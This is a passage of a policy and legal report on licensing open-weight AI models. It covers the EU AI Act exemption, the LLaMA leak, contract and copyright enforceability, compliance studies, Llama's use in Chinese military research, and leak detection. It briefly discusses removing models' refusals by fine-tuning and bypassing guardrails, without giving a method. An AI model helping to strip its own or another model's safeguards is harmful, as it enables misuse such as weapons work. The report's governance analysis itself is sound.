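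The objections are stronger against a commercial ban, which stops much lawful work to prevent a small amount of misuse. A narrow clause on biological weapons forbids almost nothing that a lawful user wants to do. Advocates can fairly answer that lists of forbidden purposes are rarely that narrow. MiniMax's, for example, includes all military work. A developer that wants such restrictions should at least describe them accurately. Willison credits Moonshot for calling K3 "open weight" rather than "open source", and Lee conceded that MiniMax should not have called the M2.7 licence a modified MIT licence.

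### The exemption under the EU AI Act

The choice of licence also affects a developer's legal duties in the European Union. The EU AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, and the Commission treats making a model available for download or through an API as placing it on the market. A developer therefore cannot avoid the Act just by offering the weights free of charge for research, or by excluding Europeans from the download while selling them API access.

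According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, open-source developers may be exempt from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, giving documentation to companies that build on the model and, if they are outside the EU, appointing a representative there. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model released under a non-commercial licence does not qualify for this exemption. The law firm summary *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*, by Slaughter and May, lists disqualifying terms, including limits to non-commercial or research use and a requirement for an additional licence above a certain number of users. To qualify, the developer also may not make money from the model. According to another law firm's summary, WilmerHale's *European Commission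 Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), offering a model under two licences counts as making money from it, but offering optional paid services may not count.

M2.7's licence would therefore probably fail the test, because it allows free non-commercial use but requires separate permission for commercial use. The licences for K3, M3 and GLM-5.3 set thresholds by revenue instead of the number of users, but the same reasoning seems to apply because some businesses need further permission. GLM-5.3-Flash's MIT licence should satisfy the condition on licence terms.

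A narrow ban on weapons might also jeopardise the exemption. WilmerHale says the licence must allow unrestricted use, which, read strictly, would rule out any restriction on use. A developer should check how the Commission treats safety terms before relying on the exemption.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a developer that ignores them takes a risk.

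The Act does not exempt the most capable models under any licence, whether MIT or non-commercial. It presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate other models with similar capabilities or impact. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, including with adversarial methods, and must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

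The licence matters more for models below the threshold, some of which may still be relevant to biological weapons. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a useful example because its training took 2.1 million chip-hours. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, which is an assumption, the total was

2,100,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10²⁴

or about a third of the way to the threshold. A developer of a similar model might keep the exemption with a permissive licence but would lose it with a non-commercial one. The Act therefore gives such developers a small incentive to choose the more permissive licence. The extra duties are mostly paperwork, so they are a poor reason to abandon a restriction that would really prevent harm.

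The rules for model developers also rarely apply to people who remove safeguards. The Commission considers someone who modifies a model to be its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, and even then their duties cover only the modification. For gpt-oss, that threshold would be about 10²⁴ operations, far more than removing the refusals requires.

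The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission planned to spend the first year cooperating closely with developers and to begin full enforcement, including fines, on 2 August 2026. Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. That extension does not cover Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 or the two MiniMax language models, all of which came out in 2026.

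## Enforcing the licence after release

Some people will follow a licence because it exists. To stop anyone else, the developer has to learn of a breach and have some way to act on it. Meta faced both problems within weeks of announcing LLaMA.

### How LLaMA spread

Meta began accepting applications for access to LLaMA on 24 February 2023. Approved researchers agreed to a non-commercial licence and received a download link. About a week later, a user of the message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

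In an interview, a programmer known as shawwn described what happened next. The torrent was going to take more than 16 hours to download, so he looked through the files that had already arrived. One of them contained the personal link Meta had sent to the leaker, and it still worked. He publicised it, and Meta shut it off within two hours. He then spent 90 minutes copying the model to Cloudflare, a cloud company that charges nothing for outgoing data. He assumed thousands of people downloaded it from there.

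Users also put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests. On 20 March Meta (2023) told GitHub that shawwn's repository llama-dl, and most or all of the copies other users had made of it, infringed its rights. GitHub acted against all 403 repositories in the network. Llama-dl appears to have held a download script rather than the weights, so removing it would have made the weights harder to find without deleting them. By then, Willison had run the version with 13 billion weights on a MacBook, and another user had run the largest version on a single data-centre chip.

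In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use. Only services with more than 700 million users had to ask for a separate licence, as Pomfret and Pang (2024) note in a Reuters report, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. The leak may have made the old restriction look pointless, but Meta also had commercial reasons for wanting businesses to use its models.

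The leak is mainly evidence about gated access. Meta screened its applicants, but one careless or dishonest recipient was enough to make the screening irrelevant. A developer that offers a public download under a non-commercial licence has no screening for a leak to bypass.

The evidence about the licence itself is mixed. Whoever posted the torrent gave the model away, so the ban on commercial use was irrelevant. The licence did slow down a group at Stanford that meant no harm. The researchers had fine-tuned LLaMA to make a model called Alpaca, and they held back its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer, turned LLaMA into a chatbot that users prompted to produce hate speech, and he said he had downloaded the model legitimately. If so, neither the screening nor the licence prevented this misuse.

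### Takedowns and pressure on hosts

Copyright notices like Meta's rely on the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which lets a website avoid liability for what its users upload if it promptly removes material when a copyright owner complains. Most sites therefore comply without deciding whether the claim is sound. The user can object, and the site may then restore the material unless the complainant sues. If the developer sues, it would have to show that it has a copyright in the weights.

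Takedowns work best against copies that are easy to find, including publicly hosted versions modified to remove refusals. Taking these copies down may hinder a novice who would not know where else to look. But takedowns do not remove torrents or copies already on people's computers.

Hosting providers are easier to pressure than anonymous users because they have an address, customers and a reputation. A letter may be enough to make a lawful host stop, but the developer first has to know which model the host is running. Yuskeselieva (2026) argues in *Beyond the source code* that cloud intermediaries preserve licence obligations in theory but make them invisible in practice. The leading example is Composer 2, a coding model that Cursor launched in March 2026 to more than a million daily users. Users of a finished product see its brand name and may never see the licence of a model underneath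 it.

Some scholars have suggested that removing a model's refusals might break US laws against hacking. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, consider this argument weak when the developer has already handed over the whole model. The DMCA also bans breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, but the US Copyright Office's position is that bypassing a model's guardrails, including by fine-tuning, does not violate this ban. A developer that wants to act against someone for removing refusals therefore has to rely on its own licence terms.

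### Contract claims

To sue for breach of contract, a developer has to show that the user agreed to the terms. Meta could probably have shown this for its approved LLaMA applicants. Agreement is harder to show when a policy is on a separate web page. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that US courts are generally sceptical of terms that a site merely links to, unless the user knew or should have known about them.

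Many users have little chance of knowing which uses a model's developer prohibits. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that the documentation for only 21.2% mentioned an acceptable use policy. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but the models' pages do not mention it. Most Qwen models also carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants broad rights without requiring users to accept any other terms, so the licence may override the policy.

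Even a valid contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If an approved researcher posts the weights online and a stranger downloads them, the developer may be able to sue the researcher but has no contract with the stranger. Henderson and Lemley point out that researchers regularly re-upload models under different licences, so later users may never see the original terms.

Non-commercial terms may also be unenforceable in the US, because federal copyright law overrides contract claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Courts disagree about which claims those are. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a ban on commercial use of a database, and courts that follow that decision would probably uphold a non-commercial licence for weights. In 2024, however, a federal judge in California rejected the social media company X's attempt to stop another firm from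 copying public posts, which X did not own. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning could count against a non-commercial licence. A ban on commercial use goes further than asking for payment, because it excludes competitors whatever they offer to pay.

They expect bans on dangerous uses to have a better chance, because such bans protect the public more than the developer's market. But they don't expect the same for safety terms that are a pretext for commercial restrictions. A developer that defends a ban on commercial use as a way to prevent misuse, as Meta did, might be suspected of using such a pretext.

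A developer that wins a lawsuit over its use policy might still gain little. A reader commenting on SpicyIP's *Discussing Lemley and Henderson's "The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions"* (2025), a post on an Indian law blog, argued that damages for breaking a use policy would probably be zero, since the harm usually falls on other people rather than the developer. A court could still order the user to stop. Damages for unlicensed commercial use are easier to calculate, because the developer can point to the fee it would have charged. A court is more likely to uphold a ban on weapons work than a ban on commercial use, but the developer has less money to gain by enforcing the weapons ban.

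The blog post covers Indian law, where the American conflict between contract and copyright does not arise. According to the post, Indian courts could still refuse to enforce terms that take away users' fair use rights, because such terms are against public policy. The same terms may therefore have different effects in different countries, although the weights are available in all of them.

Henderson and Lemley report that, by early 2025, no model developer had sued anyone for damages or a court order over the terms it sets for using its models. They suggest one reason is that developers often train models on web pages whose owners object. A developer that won a case about its own terms could make it easier for those owners to win against it.

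### Whether copyright protects weights

Copyright in the weights would let a developer restrict copying even by people who have never seen the licence, because copyright applies to everyone. Open-source licences depend on this. The owner permits copying on certain conditions, and anyone who copies without meeting them infringes the copyright. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, people who got them from someone else do not need the developer's permission to copy them, so the developer cannot threaten to withdraw it.

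Henderson and Lemley think US copyright law probably does not protect weights. Copyright requires a human author, but training sets the individual numbers automatically. People choose the data and the training method, though these choices influence the weights only in a general way. For similar reasons, the Copyright Office has refused to treat a person's instructions to an image generator as authorship of the image. Copyright also does not cover methods of operation, and weights are largely functional.

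The best argument for copyright in weights is that courts protect compiled software, which is also a long string of numbers that people cannot read, and that someone who downloads weights copies all of them exactly. Henderson and Lemley reply that compiled software is a translation of code that a person wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. Chae and colleagues also consider copyright in weights unlikely, but note that no court has settled the question. In its notice to GitHub, Meta asserted rights in LLaMA without explaining their basis.

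Anyone who downloaded LLaMA from the torrent without accepting Meta's terms may therefore have had no legal duty to follow the ban on commercial use. The same would be true of someone who gets M2.7 from a friend. Henderson and Lemley conclude that lawmakers should forbid harmful uses directly instead of relying on private licence terms. Such a law would bind everyone, but the authorities would still have to find violators.

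### Court rulings in 2025 and 2026

A Chinese court has found another way to protect weights, through unfair competition law. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) describes how Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, sued over its model for turning selfies into cartoon characters after a company called Yiruike launched a similar effect in a rival app. The court found the two models highly identical in structure and in the data of some internal layers, and Yiruike did not provide evidence of substantial differences. On 31 March 2025 the court ruled for Douyin, but held that copyright did not protect the model.

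In September 2025 China's Supreme People's Court included a case on the weights of a Douyin model in its list of typical unfair competition cases, which it publishes to make rulings more consistent (China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*). The case could help companies such as MiniMax and Moonshot AI against a rival in China that never accepted their terms. But Douyin's model was part of an app, and it is unclear how a court would treat weights that a company had deliberately published. Unfair competition law also requires something like a competitor, so it might apply to an unlicensed host but hardly to a novice or a terrorist group.

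European courts have instead considered whether weights contain unlawful copies of the works used in training. The High Court in London held that the weights of Stability AI's image generator were not infringing copies, a ruling that was under appeal in February 2026. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026) contrasts this with a Munich court's finding that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics. The Munich court issued a preliminary ruling in July 2026 in a similar case involving the music generator Suno, according to *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies?* (2026). These cases do not decide whether developers own the weights. If other courts follow Munich, a songwriter could have stronger legal grounds than the developer to demand that a website remove a model.

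### How often licence terms survive

The largest study of compliance is *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, by Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025). They collected records of about 1.6 million models and 365,000 data sets up to April 2025, then selected the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes. They searched GitHub for Python files that named these models, and analysed the code to check that it ran the model rather than just mentioning it in a comment. This left about 136,000 software projects that used 6,999 models. They then compared each model's licence with the licences they found in the projects that used it.

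The licences conflicted in 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and a project, mostly because the project had a permissive licence and the model did not. Only 6.7% of links from non-commercial models led to a project that kept non-commercial terms. For models under AI-specific licences, which often restrict use, the figure was 0.4%.

These figures probably overstate how often people break the terms. A project's licence normally covers its own code. A student can publish a script under the MIT licence that downloads a non-commercial model when someone runs it, without relicensing the model or earning any money. The total also depends on what counts as a conflict. When Jewitt and colleagues applied a compatibility table used by the European Commission, the share fell to 3.2%, and with one from an earlier study it fell to 1.1%. They say the older tables miss a requirement, common in AI licences,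 to pass on the original terms. Their study also relies on licence labels, which uploaders sometimes get wrong.

When a project reuses a model without passing on its licence terms, the omission matters even if nobody has broken those terms yet. A person who sees only the project's MIT licence will not learn that the model's developer forbids weapons work, and the developer will find it harder to argue that this person agreed to the ban.

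*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers about two million models on Hugging Face, reports that licences tend to become more permissive as people adapt one model into another, and suggests that commercial and social pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 4,077 models labelled with permissive licences. Only 3.2% included both the licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of software applications. These omissions are probably careless, but they cast doubt on whether the same community will reliably pass on more demanding terms.

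None of these studies measured misuse. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* explains that code-scanning software can find a restricted model in a project but is much worse at showing what people use the model for, and describes tools for checking compliance with use restrictions as "severely lacking".

### Llama in Chinese military research

The best-known apparent breach of a use restriction became known because the people responsible had published it. In June 2024 six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a version of Llama they had fine-tuned to answer military questions. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. They intended ChatBIT for intelligence work and said it might later help with strategic planning and command decisions. Pomfret and Pang reported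 this on 1 November, and also reported on a separate paper about using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming enemy electronics from aircraft.

Meta's terms forbade military use, and its director of public policy told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorized". A Meta vice president, Joelle Pineau, questioned how much the researchers could have achieved with only 100,000 military dialogue records. The company also called the model outdated and said it mattered little compared with China's own spending on AI, according to PhoneArena's *Meta is letting the US military access its AI models*. Meta may be right about the danger, since Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, but the company did not say that it could make the researchers stop.

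It is not entirely clear which terms applied, because Pomfret and Pang name the model as Llama 2 but give its release date as February 2023, when Meta announced the original LLaMA. If the researchers used the original, they may have had a leaked copy, whereas they could have downloaded Llama 2 openly under terms that banned military use. A licence that banned only commercial use would probably not have prohibited the work, because the institutes were not selling anything.

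Within days Meta made an exception to its ban so that US national security agencies could use Llama. Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that the case showed the need for the ENFORCE Act, a bill that could have stopped US developers from publishing weights at all (Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*). He was proposing to control who could get the weights, which the licence had not done.

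### What a developer can detect

A developer can help trace leaks from a gated release by marking each recipient's copy with tiny changes to the weights. The LLaMA torrent was marked by accident because it contained a personal download link, and shawwn thought Meta could have identified the leaker by checking the link against its records. Marking isn't working if leaked files turn up without a readable mark, or if the mark disappears when the developer fine-tunes, compresses or merges a test copy.

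Marks are less useful for a public download, because everyone gets the same file. They might reveal which model a suspicious service is running, but not who downloaded it. Some developers also add hidden patterns, called watermarks, to a model's text. If separate software adds the watermark, a person running the model can switch that software off. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* describes both kinds of mark as promising but says that good methods for tracing models and their outputs do not yet exist.

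Agreements with hosting providers give the developer more information, especially if they require the host to report serious misuse attempts as well as block them. The developer can test a host's filters by opening an ordinary customer account and sending requests that the host should block. Warning signs include test requests getting through, a host with heavy traffic never reporting anything, and customers moving to unlicensed services, especially ones that offer the model under a different name.

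Incident reports can come from users, researchers or journalists. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* suggests public forums where people could report violations, as they already do for open-source software. A developer would have to investigate the reports and tell hosts when it found a serious problem. The system is not working if the developer mostly receives complaints about missing copyright notices, or learns of serious misuse from the press. The ChatBIT paper had been out for at least four months when Reuters reported on it. An absence of reports could mean either that nobody is misusing the model or that nobody has noticed.

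The developer cannot detect private misuse, such as a person asking for help with a pathogen on their own computer, someone removing the model's refusals and keeping the altered copy, or a state laboratory using the model in unpublished work. Renting a machine leaves a billing record, but it shows only the hours of computing. Hugging Face may have a record of the original download among hundreds of thousands of others. The first outside sign of a pathogen project might be a suspicious order to a DNA supplier, which the developer would not see.
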